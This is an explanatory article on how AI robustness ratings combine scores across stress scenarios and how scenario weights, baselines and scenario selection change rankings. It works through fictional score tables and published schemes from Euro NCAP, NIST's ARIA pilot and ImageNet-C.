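# Rating AI systems for robustness across stress scenarios, and how scenario weights change the ranking

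## What is a scenario-based robustness rating?

A scenario-based robustness rating is a score or grade for how well an AI system performs across a fixed set of situations, most of them harder than ordinary use. Testers score the system in each situation and combine the scores into one result. Buyers, regulators and others can then compare systems without reading every test log. But two competent teams can combine identical test results in different, defensible ways and recommend different systems.

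### Robustness and average performance

Robustness here means maintaining performance when conditions change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) officially defines "contextual robustness" as a system's ability to keep performing as well as before in "a variety of circumstances", including real-world contexts and the expectations that users bring to them.

Other official wordings differ in ways that matter for testing. A draft standard on neural networks from ISO/IEC, two international standards bodies, uses the phrase "locally varying conditions", which suggests small departures from a normal input. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a technical report the EU has already adopted as a standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, but no tester can try every circumstance. NIST's "variety"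 is at least testable, though someone still has to specify which circumstances it includes.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but sets no metrics or pass marks. Writing about the Act, Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim of robustness is too vague to check until it specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". What must stay stable depends on the system's job. For a filter that picks videos for children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the share of approved videos that are harmless should stay stable. The disturbances that matter also depend on the job. Resistance to deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist using a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

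A system can have a high average score without being robust, because near-perfect results in ordinary use can offset a collapse under attack. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate robustness from raw ability. They test an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) on the same tasks with and without some disturbance, then divide its success rate under disturbance by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that stays at 40% scores 1, even though it completes fewer tasks in both conditions.

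They applied this to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using simulated tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Most models scored close to the maximum on the first two. Their scores still differed on reworded instructions, which is odd, since a reworded request should be easier to handle than a broken tool. Their overall reliability score, of which robustness makes up a third, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Robustness was probably not the main reason reliability rose so little, since it generally improved with model size, while consistency across repeated runs often did not. The measurements come from AI agents on two benchmarks and exclude deliberate attacks.

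"Robust" can mean the level a system reaches under stress or the share of its ordinary performance that it keeps. The word is ambiguous in other fields too. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, who study planning for water supply and floods, note in *Robustness Metrics* that people in their field use it for insensitivity to change, for never falling far behind the best available option, and for avoiding very bad outcomes.

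### The parts of a rating

A *scenario* is a specified situation in which testers try a system, such as ordinary use, degraded input or hostile pressure. A *stress scenario* is one they chose because it is harder than ordinary use. In NIST's pilot evaluation, "scenario" instead means the task, such as planning a meal, and attack by testers is a "testing level". The *score table* has one row per system and one column per scenario.

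An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns a system's row into one number or one rank. If it produces a number, that number is the *composite score*. A common rule is the weighted mean, in which each scenario has a *scenario weight*, meaning its share of the composite score. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. With four scenarios, scores s₁ to s₄ and weights w₁ to w₄,

composite score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

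A *rating* is a system's level on a scale, such as 71.5 out of 100 or "adequate", while a *ranking* is the order of several systems. A single system can be rated on its own, but a ranking needs at least two and does not show whether any of them is good enough, since the best of a weak group still comes first. Systems with the same grade can also have different ranks, in which case the ranking may depend on differences too small to change the grade.

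Scenario weights are different from criterion weights. A criterion is something people value in a system, such as accuracy, low cost or speed. A scenario is a state of the outside world in which the system has to deliver those things. *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning* (Stewart, French and Rios, 2013) covers strategic planning, where the options are policies. It treats each pairing of a scenario with a criterion as a separate "metacriterion". For AI systems, three criteria in four scenarios would give each system twelve scores.

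The two sorts of weight need different justifications. Saying that accuracy should count twice as much as cost is a claim about what the user cares about. Saying that hostile pressure should count twice as much as ordinary use might be a claim about how often attacks happen, how much damage they do, or both. Keeping the pairings separate also allows for preferences that change with the situation. For example, a hospital might accept slow answers on a normal day but not in an emergency. If a composite score mixes both sorts of weight into one set of percentages, it is hard to tell which claim its makers had in mind.

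### A worked score table

The table below uses one criterion, the percentage of tasks a system completes correctly, so the only weights are those on the scenarios. The systems and scores are fictional. "Degraded input" means problems such as typing errors and missing fields. "Unfamiliar setting" means the same job in an organisation with different tools and conventions. "Hostile pressure" means that users are trying to make the system fail. The last column shows the composite score with a weight of 0.25 on each scenario.

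| System | Ordinary use | Degraded input | Unfamiliar setting | Hostile pressure | Composite, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 86 | 72 | 30 | 71.5 |
| B | 78 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 68.5 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70.0 |

With equal weights, A ranks first, C second and B third. Only three points separate A from B, so a scale with coarse grades would probably give all three systems the same grade. Their scores in individual scenarios differ widely, however. A is excellent until it is attacked, when it fails seven tasks in ten. B is mediocre in ordinary use, but its score falls the least as conditions get worse. C does nearly as well as A in ordinary use and nearly as well as B under attack, but it scores the lowest of the three in an unfamiliar setting.

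The composite score shows none of that. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries, warns that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. A's score of 30 is such a failing, and a reader who saw only "71.5, ranked first" would have no reason to suspect it.

### Dominance, and when weights matter

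One system *dominates* another when it scores at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. No system in the table dominates another. A beats both rivals in the first three columns and loses to both under hostile pressure. C beats B in ordinary use and with degraded input but loses to B in the other two scenarios.

Weights can change the order because, with a weighted mean, the gap between two composite scores is the weighted mean of the gaps in the separate columns. A's gaps over B are +20, +14, +6 and −28. With equal weights, these average +3, so A leads. If hostile pressure is weighted 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, the first three gaps add 0.2 × 40 = 8, the last subtracts 0.4 × 28 = 11.2, and A trails by 3.2. The same test results then give composite scores of 66.4 for B, 66.0 for C and 63.2 for A, the reverse of the equal-weight ranking.

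Suppose a fourth fictional system, D, scores 85, 75, 58 and 45. C dominates D because it scores higher in every scenario, by 5, 5, 2 and 5 points. The weighted mean of these gaps is always between 2 and 5, so C stays ahead of D whatever weights people give the scenarios.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the general result that one option's weighted mean is at least as high as another's under every possible weighting if, and only if, the first option scores at least as well in every dimension. They were writing about indices of national welfare, such as the Human Development Index, but the proof is plain algebra and applies equally to AI score tables. The argument about C and D proves one direction: if no gap is negative, no weighted mean of the gaps can be negative. For the other direction, if the first option is behind in some dimension,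 it loses when all the weight is on that dimension. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two systems only if neither dominates the other.

Dominance also does not depend on how testers scale the scores. Foster and colleagues point out that a dominant option remains dominant even if each column is stretched or squeezed differently, as long as higher scores stay higher. The same changes can alter the result of an ordinary weighted comparison. Dominance's independence from scale is useful for AI tests, where ten points may be much harder to gain in one scenario than in another.

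When neither system dominates the other, some weighting reverses their order, but it may be a weighting that nobody would defend. For example, if a rival beat A by one point under hostile pressure and lost to it by 20 points in every other scenario, hostile pressure would need more than 95% of the weight for the rival to rank above A.

The other caution is that a ranking can depend on how robustness is defined, even when one system outscores another in every scenario. The order holds for metrics on which a higher score never counts against a system, but some metrics lack this property. McPhail and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that two options keep the same order under any robustness metric if their relative performance is the same in all scenarios. Their paper acknowledges that a metric combining the mean with the variance can count a higher score against an option.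 Similarly, a system that scores 40 in all four scenarios scores well below B in each, but it keeps 100% of its ordinary performance under stress and B does not. A metric based on the share of performance kept would therefore rank it above B, even though B would be more useful to someone who has to get work done.

### Four choices behind any rating

According to McPhail and colleagues, every robustness calculation requires a set of options, a measure of performance, and the scenarios in which to apply it. A formula then reduces each option's results to one value. The OECD handbook likewise treats selecting indicators, converting them to a common scale, weighting them and aggregating them as separate steps in building an index. For AI systems, this leaves four choices once the systems to compare have been selected.

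The choice of scenarios determines the table's columns. If the tester left out hostile pressure, system A would score highest in every column and rank first whatever the weights. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect on a weighted mean as giving it a weight of zero, but it is harder to notice.

The scoring method used within each scenario determines what the numbers in its column mean. The fictional table uses the percentage of tasks completed. Rabanser and colleagues would instead divide each stress score by the score in ordinary use. By this measure, A keeps an average of 64% of its ordinary performance across the three stress scenarios, C keeps 70% and B keeps 84%. The ranking is again B, C, A, this time with equal weights on the stress scenarios.

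The aggregation rule determines how far a high score in one scenario can compensate for a low score in another. With a weighted mean, the compensation is point for point after weighting. Other rules limit or forbid this compensation, for example by counting only a system's worst score.

The weights are the most visible of the four and the most disputed. The OECD handbook lists political dispute over the choice of indicators and weights among the drawbacks of composites. It also describes "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they regard the weighting as arbitrary. For AI systems, that would mean publishing only the score table. This is a respectable position, and it would spare readers the misleading 71.5. But a buyer choosing between A and B would still have to decide whether B's 28-point lead under hostile pressure is worth more than A's advantage in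 the other three columns.

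## How are such ratings built in practice?

Three published ratings show how testers make these choices. Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars and awards them stars, began scoring the robustness of automatic braking and steering in 2026. NIST has piloted an index for applications built on large language models. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers, is now mostly of historical interest, but its formula is a clear example of weights that nobody set deliberately. In all three, a scenario's influence on the final result can differ considerably from what the stated weights suggest.

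### Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance assessment

A car may brake perfectly at the exact speeds and positions of a known test, then do much worse when a pedestrian's path changes slightly or another car is parked nearby. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues give this as the reason for Euro NCAP's new scheme. They worry that manufacturers can tune a system to a narrow set of test points and earn a high score that overstates its safety on the road.

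Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored each car out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The crash-avoidance stage gives 60 points for frontal collisions, 20 for lane departures and 20 for low-speed collisions, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

The scenarios are staged near-collisions, such as when the car ahead brakes or a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Testers run each scenario in a *standard range*, which Euro NCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* defines as the scenario's "most basic and controlled" form, and in an *extended range*, with different speeds and points of impact. A *robustness layer* adds a further complication to a test.

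Even the basic tests are broader than they used to be. The scenario with a braking car ahead once had four test cases, all at one combination of speeds and one point of impact. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact across the standard and extended ranges. A car therefore needs some robustness to do well even before any layers are applied.

Robustness layers come in two groups. Decision-and-control layers mostly change how the test car or the other road user moves. The other road user may travel at a slightly different speed, start from another place or approach at another angle, or a person rather than a steering robot may drive the test car. One test in Euro NCAP's *Verification Conditions for Robustness Layers* (2025) repeats a standard pedestrian crossing with the pedestrian moving at 8 km/h. Perception layers change what the car's sensors pick up, for instance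 through rain, glare, dark clothing or roadside clutter.

Palao and colleagues chose among variations based on whether they mattered in real crashes, challenged current systems and could be repeated reliably by laboratories. They also limited how hard some tests could get. In lane-departure tests with another vehicle, they restricted the point of impact so that the car crossed the lane marking less than three seconds before the collision. Otherwise the car would have needed to detect the other vehicle unrealistically early.

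For decision-and-control layers, the manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform. Euro NCAP then randomly picks verification tests from the standard range and one layer for each scenario, and runs the tests with that layer added. If the car does worse than predicted for the closest standard test, it fails the layer for that scenario, and the testers run the remaining verification tests without the layer.

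This procedure measures how much of its ordinary performance a car keeps, so a consistently poor car could otherwise earn robustness points. Euro NCAP therefore awards these points only in scenarios where the car has earned at least 50% of the available standard-range score. A car with 49% gets no robustness points in that scenario, while a car with 50% can get all of them.

For perception layers, Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance in difficult conditions as long as the function stays available. It relies mainly on manufacturers' data but reserves the right to check certain layers on the track. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is "not fully independent" for this part of the assessment and describe the arrangement as transitional.

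That is a weakness, because perception layers exposed serious problems in some cars. In Euro NCAP's early research, changes in movement more often caused the larger performance drops, but a parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian was enough to cause large drops in some systems that had scored well in the basic test. The published overview is qualitative and covers only four vehicles, so it does not show how common such failures are.

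### What the 80/10/10 split rewards

In frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score comes from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from the robustness layers. Low-speed collisions also have wider test ranges, but Euro NCAP has postponed their robustness layers to 2029. Multiplying the shares by the points available gives approximately:

| Type of collision | Standard range | Extended range | Robustness layers |
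|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal (60 points) | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Lane departure (20 points) | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The layers are therefore worth about 8 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. A manufacturer gains 4.8 points by raising its standard-range score in frontal collisions by ten percentage points, but only 0.6 points from the same improvement in the layers. Unless robustness is much easier to improve, the split mostly rewards good results in the standard-range tests.

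The star thresholds further reduce the pressure to do well in the layers. Euro NCAP's *Protocol Overall Assessment* (2026) requires a car to score at least 80% in every stage for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one. A car with no points from the layers could still score up to 92 in crash avoidance, and would need about 87% of the remaining points to reach 80. Because the thresholds are ten points apart, losing the layers' 8 points could lower a car's rating by at most one star, leaving aside extra constraints that Euro NCAP calls backstops. The protocol also includes a "soft landing" for 2026 and 2027, so the full thresholds may not apply yet.

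Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good overall rating, and they expect later versions of the scheme to give robustness more weight. They start small because laboratories have to be able to repeat the tests, the testing burden has to stay manageable, and manufacturers benefit from a predictable timetable.

Those are decent reasons to give a new kind of test a low weight, since an unreliable measurement with a high weight could make the whole rating unreliable. But they are unrelated to how often real crashes involve glare, clutter or an odd angle of approach, so the 10% is not an estimate of how much danger those conditions cause.

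If a similar split gave ordinary use a weight of 0.8 and divided the remaining 0.2 equally among the three stress scenarios, the fictional systems A, C and B would score 90.9, 84.7 and 75.5. A's lead over B would grow from 3 points to more than 15, despite A's collapse under hostile pressure. The arithmetic is the same as Euro NCAP's, although Euro NCAP's standard range is a tougher baseline than ordinary use because every test in it is an emergency.

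A car can make up for lost robustness points with points from other crash-avoidance tests, but a high crash-avoidance score cannot make up for poor crash protection. Under Euro NCAP's "worst score principle", a car's lowest-scoring stage determines its stars. For example, a car that scored 95, 92, 81 and 68 in the four stages would average 84 but get only three stars.

Euro NCAP's separate scheme for commercial vehicles uses both weights and minimum scores. The *CV Protocol Overall Assessment* gives each stage a weight, but only to calculate an average for the annual Best in Class ranking. The stars depend on minimum scores in every stage. If the car thresholds applied, a van with 95 in three stages and 69 in the fourth would get two fewer stars than a van with 80 in all four, despite its higher equally weighted average. A buyer who wanted to avoid a serious weakness would therefore do better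 to look at the stars.

### NIST's Contextual Robustness Index

NIST's rating has no stated percentages. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing spoilers, planning meals that fit a user's diet, or giving travel advice.

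The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. NIST explains in its instructions to testers that spoilers represent privileged content, such as private or dangerous information. Dietary requirements represent risks from personalisation, including harmful bias, and travel advice represents the risk that a model will confidently give false information.

NIST tested the applications in three ways, which correspond to the columns of a score table. *Model testing* uses a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they might in everyday life. Trained annotators then label what happened in the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires about their experience.

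An application can break a rule by releasing prohibited information or by withholding information it should have given. Counting the second kind of violation is sensible, because otherwise an application could get a perfect score by refusing every request. Applying such a definition still takes judgement. Annotators found a violation in 185 of the 630 yes-or-no decisions that NIST lists as non-calibrated (29%), and in 49 of the 267 calibrated ones (18%). The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration might not explain the whole difference, but some uncertainty enters before anyone combines the scores.

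NIST combines the individual labels and questionnaire answers using what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a *measurement tree*. The labels and answers are at the bottom, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean greater risk. Each point higher up summarises the points directly below it, using a formula the designers choose. The number at the top is the Contextual Robustness Index, which in the pilot covers only the risk that an application is not valid and reliable.

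The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the responses to each question across conversations.
2. Combine the questions into one score for annotators and, where there were human testers, one for users.
3. Average the annotator and user scores for each kind of testing. Model testing has only an annotator score.
4. Take the highest of the three results as the index.

Greenberg and colleagues use means in the first three steps, except for some medians in field testing, and a maximum in the last step. The example scores in the NIST report fit this description. In red teaming, the travel planner's annotator score of 3.52 and user score of 2.24 average 2.88. That is higher than its scores in the other two kinds of testing, so its index is also 2.88.

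| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published index (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three, for comparison | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The last row, which is not part of NIST's results, shows how much the final step matters. When that step takes the maximum, the final score depends only on whichever of the three kinds of testing has the worst score.

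The meal planner shows the drawback of this approach. Its index of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists just eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues warn that small samples produced the high scores, which then passed directly up the tree. People who used the meal planner in field testing rated it much less risky, at 2.03. They may have missed problems that the annotators noticed. Alternatively, the application may cope badly with automated single prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The maximum can flag a possible problem, but it cannot show which of these explanations is right.

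The TV application's overall risk score depends on a choice at a lower level of the calculation, where NIST combines user scores from field testing by taking the median rather than the mean. The five user scores are 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then have been the highest score and therefore the overall risk score. That would have lowered the overall score by 0.74 and made the main problem appear to be hostile use rather than everyday use.

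The structure of the tree also creates weights. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate different groupings with the four data points 1, 3, 2 and 2. If a designer pairs them in that order, each pair averages 2, and so does the whole tree. If the designer instead puts the 1 in its own group and the other three in a second group, the group means are 1 and 2.33, and the overall result is 1.67. The data and the formula are the same, but the 1 has a weight of one quarter in the first tree and one half in the second.

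In the index, the travel planner's red-teaming score combines two measures from users and eight from annotators, and the two groups count equally. Each user measure therefore has a weight of one quarter, and each annotator measure has a weight of one sixteenth. The measure based on how many attacks the red teamers reported as successful thus counts four times as much as the annotators' measure of broken rules. There may be a good argument for this weighting, but readers have to work it out by counting the measures in each group.

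NIST plans to explore weighting the indicators and to find ways to carry measurement uncertainty through the tree. Explicit weights would make imbalances like this one easier to see and dispute. But if the top of the tree still took the maximum, weights lower down would affect the index only through the kind of testing that had the worst score.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the applications. NIST warns that comparisons between the example columns are not meaningful, because each column represents a different application doing a different task. For example, the travel planner's 2.88 does not show that it is safer than the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

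Measurement trees can support comparisons in principle. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and formulas have a partial order if each formula produces values that can be ordered. One tree ranks at or above another only if it does so at every point, from the individual data to the top. This is a strict condition, related to dominance, and it will leave many pairs of applications unranked. That seems appropriate, since Greenberg and colleagues consider the method better suited, for now, to describing AI models than to comparing them.

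ARIA also has a narrower purpose than a consumer rating. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme is not for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people who want to run one on an AI application.

### ImageNet-C and the baseline as a hidden weight

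ImageNet-C has a much simpler structure and gives every scenario the same weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They started with the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model assigns each picture to one of 1,000 categories. They then damaged the pictures in 15 ways, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and heavy compression. They applied each type of damage at five severities, producing 75 damaged copies of the test.

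The scoring starts with a model's error rate, the percentage of pictures it classifies wrongly. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up the model's error rates at the five severities and divided the total by the corresponding total for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. They then averaged the 15 ratios:

corruption error = model's total error ÷ AlexNet's total error

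mean corruption error = average of the 15 corruption errors, as a percentage.

Each model's errors are divided by those of a common reference model, AlexNet, so AlexNet scores 100% by definition and lower is better. The division was meant to make the results more comparable, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does.

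It also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error was about 89% with one type of noise, called Gaussian noise, and about 56% with altered brightness. Suppose that a benchmark used only these two corruptions, and that two fictional models, P and Q, had the following average errors:

| Model | Error with noise | Error with altered brightness | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
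|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 35% | 42.5% | 59.3% |
| Q | 60% | 27% | 43.5% | 57.8% |

P makes fewer errors on average, but Q has the better (lower) corruption score. P's score is 0.593, the average of 50 ÷ 89 = 0.562 and 35 ÷ 56 = 0.625. Q's score is 0.578, the average of 60 ÷ 89 = 0.674 and 27 ÷ 56 = 0.482.

The ranking changes because dividing by a smaller number makes each percentage point count for more. One point of error with altered brightness adds 1/56 to the total before averaging, while one point with noise adds only 1/89. This produces the same ranking as giving the raw errors weights of 0.61 for brightness and 0.39 for noise. When the ratios are weighted equally, each corruption's weight on the raw errors is proportional to one divided by the baseline model's error on that corruption.

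If the designers replaced AlexNet with a reference model that made equally many errors on both corruptions, the hidden weights would become equal and P would rank first, even though nobody had retested P or Q or changed the published weights. A critic who looked only at the published weights would miss that the choice of reference model determined the ranking.

The plain average is not neutral either. If models differ by 30 points on one corruption and by 3 on another, the first will usually dominate the average, whether or not it matters more in practice. Some adjustment for difficulty may therefore be reasonable, but the choice of adjustment needs defending. AlexNet's low error rate on a corruption is not an obvious reason to give more weight to other models' errors on it. A company that makes night-time security cameras would probably want noise to count for more, however high AlexNet's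 error rate on it was.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also offered a relative version of the score. It subtracts each model's error on undamaged pictures before dividing, so it measures how much worse a model gets when pictures are damaged, rather than how many mistakes it makes in total. By this measure, they found little change in robustness between AlexNet and the later, much more accurate ResNet models. The ResNets made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures largely because they made fewer mistakes on all pictures.

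Researchers have since extended the benchmark and proposed replacements. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar and colleagues, 2022) added corruptions that account for a scene's depth and shape, such as fog that thickens with distance. A more basic problem is that many modern models have trained on enormous collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and compression damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the original corruptions are now familiar to these models, and that high scores may partly reflect exposure during training. It proposes six artificial distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain. The best models tested matched or beat the best human observers on them, so these distortions may not stay difficult for long either.

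## Which scenarios belong in the set?

A robustness score covers only the conditions that evaluators chose to test. They can't test every condition, so the set is a sample, and every way of sampling overrepresents some kind of scenario. If all scenarios then count equally, that kind gets extra weight in the result, even though nobody chose to give it any.

### Ways to choose scenarios

Planners often sort scenarios by purpose. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "predictive" scenarios, which describe what is likely to happen, from "explorative" ones, which describe what could happen. "Normative" scenarios start from an outcome of interest, such as a plan failing, and work back to the conditions that produce it. The distinction matters for AI tests too, because a score of 60% is a rough forecast of how often the system will work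 if the scenarios describe likely conditions, but not if testers picked them because they cause failures.

The most obvious source of scenarios is past incidents. If a certain kind of request has made a chatbot leak customer records, testers can use that request as a scenario. Such scenarios are realistic because they have already happened. But past incidents over-represent failures that somebody noticed and reported. Slightly wrong tax advice given to thousands of people, for example, may get less news coverage than an insult to one customer. Incidents also reflect past systems and safeguards, so they are a poor guide to new kinds of failure.

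Experts can suggest scenarios that have not happened yet. McPhail and colleagues report that in water planning, sets that rely on human input usually contain about three to nine scenarios, while computer-generated sets contain roughly 100 to 15,000. A short, hand-written set over-represents what the people who wrote it know best and can easily imagine. For example, a panel of security researchers will probably propose many attacks and few typing errors.

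A grid is more systematic. Testers choose several levels for each condition, such as the share of misspelled words or the length of the conversation, and test every combination. Five conditions with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. Only 2⁵ = 32 of them use a middle level for every condition, so about 97% have at least one condition at its lowest or highest level. Many of the combinations may hardly ever occur in practice, yet each counts as much as a common one.

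Random sampling over-represents different scenarios depending on what testers sample from. Most real user sessions are routine. If one session in 1,000 involves an attack, a random sample of 500 sessions has about a 61% chance of containing none. Testers could instead draw each condition at random from a range, but then the mix of scenarios depends on the range. If they widen the range for misspelled words from 0–10% to 0–50%, about 80% of the new scenarios will have more misspelled words than any of the old ones.

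Testers can also search for conditions that make a system fail, as red teamers do. This is the best way to find unknown weaknesses, but it over-represents the weaknesses of whichever system the testers searched. For example, ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that various models based on the ResNet-50 architecture had misclassified (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*).

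Choosing scenarios because one system failed them biases the ranking against that system. Suppose two systems each fail 20% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the tasks that the first system failed, it scores 0% and the second scores about 80%, although they are equally good. It would be fairer to search equally hard for failures in every system under comparison.

Each method of choosing scenarios has its own bias, so it probably makes sense to use several and record where each scenario came from. Readers could then check whether a system that leads on scenarios drawn from past incidents also leads on those found by search.

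### How selection sets the weights

The fictional score table has one column for hostile pressure. Suppose a tester splits it into two columns, one for users who pose as administrators and one for users who hide instructions in documents, and each system gets the same score in both. With equal weights, each of the five columns now counts for 0.2, so hostile pressure counts for 0.4 in total.

| System | One hostile scenario out of four | Two hostile scenarios out of five |
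|---|---|---|
| A | 71.5 | 63.2 |
| B | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| C | 70.0 | 66.0 |

The winner changes from A to B. The new scores are the same as if the weight on hostile pressure had been raised to 0.4 in the original table, but the published weights are still equal.

Splitting a scenario can also shift the scores in the other direction. If the tester instead splits ordinary use, for example into morning and afternoon sessions, A scores 76.8, C scores 74.0 and B scores 70.4. A's lead over B grows from 3 points to 6.4. The company that makes A would therefore have a reason to propose more varieties of ordinary use, and each proposal might sound reasonable.

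Counting a condition twice can be reasonable, since the two kinds of attack might both be common or might call for different defences. But the tester should then argue for a weight of 0.4 on hostile pressure, rather than let it follow from how finely they divided the attacks.

### How much selection mattered in water planning

Research on planning under uncertainty offers some direct evidence of how much the choice of scenarios matters. McPhail and colleagues used the Lake Problem, a hypothetical case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. They compared 4,611 plans on the highest phosphorus level, the share of time pollution stayed below a critical threshold, and economic benefit.

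Each scenario combined values for five uncertain quantities, such as how much pollution enters the lake naturally and how quickly the lake removes it. McPhail and colleagues used three methods to generate 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each. "Diverse" sets clustered around four distinct futures, "targeted" sets ran from the worst combination of conditions to the best, and "uniform" sets spread over the whole range of combinations. For each set, the researchers calculated the robustness of every plan using 11 formulas, including the plan's mean and worst results.

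Changing the type of scenario set often changed the robustness values by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on the order of the plans, as measured by Kendall's tau. This statistic compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The number of scenarios in a set generally mattered less than how they were spread out.

Three formulas that describe the shape or spread of a plan's results, rather than their general level, sometimes produced quite different rankings. The best-case formula did too when applied to the share of time below the threshold. Almost every plan reached 100% in some scenario, and with so many plans tied, one plan dropping to 99% was enough to reduce the measured agreement.

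Values move more easily than ranks because a change in the scenarios reverses an order only when it affects the systems differently. If a tougher attack test lowered each fictional system's attack score by ten points, every composite score would fall by 2.5 and the order would stay the same. The lake plans may have responded to harder conditions in similar ways, whereas A and B have opposite strengths. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to be particular to the lake case.

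Other planning studies are less reassuring. McPhail and colleagues describe an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan outperformed an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but did worse when the range was wide. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, studied reservoir management in Tanzania. They point out that a few unfavourable climate scenarios can strongly influence the results, because most robustness formulas are sensitive to scenarios in which a system does badly. When they optimised for different groups of climate scenarios, the recommended designs differed in important ways.

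If developers use a published test to improve their AI systems, the choice of scenarios affects what they build as well as how it scores. The lake study could not have found this effect, because its plans stayed the same while the scenarios changed.

Adding more scenarios may not help much. *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (2024) found that fewer scenarios than earlier studies had used were enough to rank policies accurately for Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. The number needed depended on the objective and the robustness formula.

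### Measuring redundancy

Exact duplicates are easy to spot, but two scenarios with different names and tasks may still give testers almost the same information about every system. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) proposes a quick check for such overlap, the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent signals a table of scores contains.

The calculation first subtracts each column's average, so that only differences between systems remain. It then splits those differences into separate patterns, such as being better at everything or being better at mathematics than at following instructions. Each pattern has a strength, λ, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. (In technical terms, the strengths are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.) The formula is

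participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, the ratio is 1. If six patterns account for equal shares, it is 6.

For example, if two scenarios have equally spread scores with a correlation of r, their strengths are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1 + r²). If the scenarios are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the ratio is 2. If r is 0.96, the ratio is 1.04, so the second scenario adds very little.

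Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 language models. The benchmarks are tests of general ability rather than stress tests. The six scores behaved like about 1.7 independent ones, and the figure ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of models. The rankings from two of the benchmarks, BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 academic subjects), had a correlation of 0.96. Together, these two made up a third of the average.

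When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the participation ratio changed by less than 0.02, but the leading model fell to fourth place. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The winner can therefore change even when tau is high, which is another reason not to be too reassured by the lake study.

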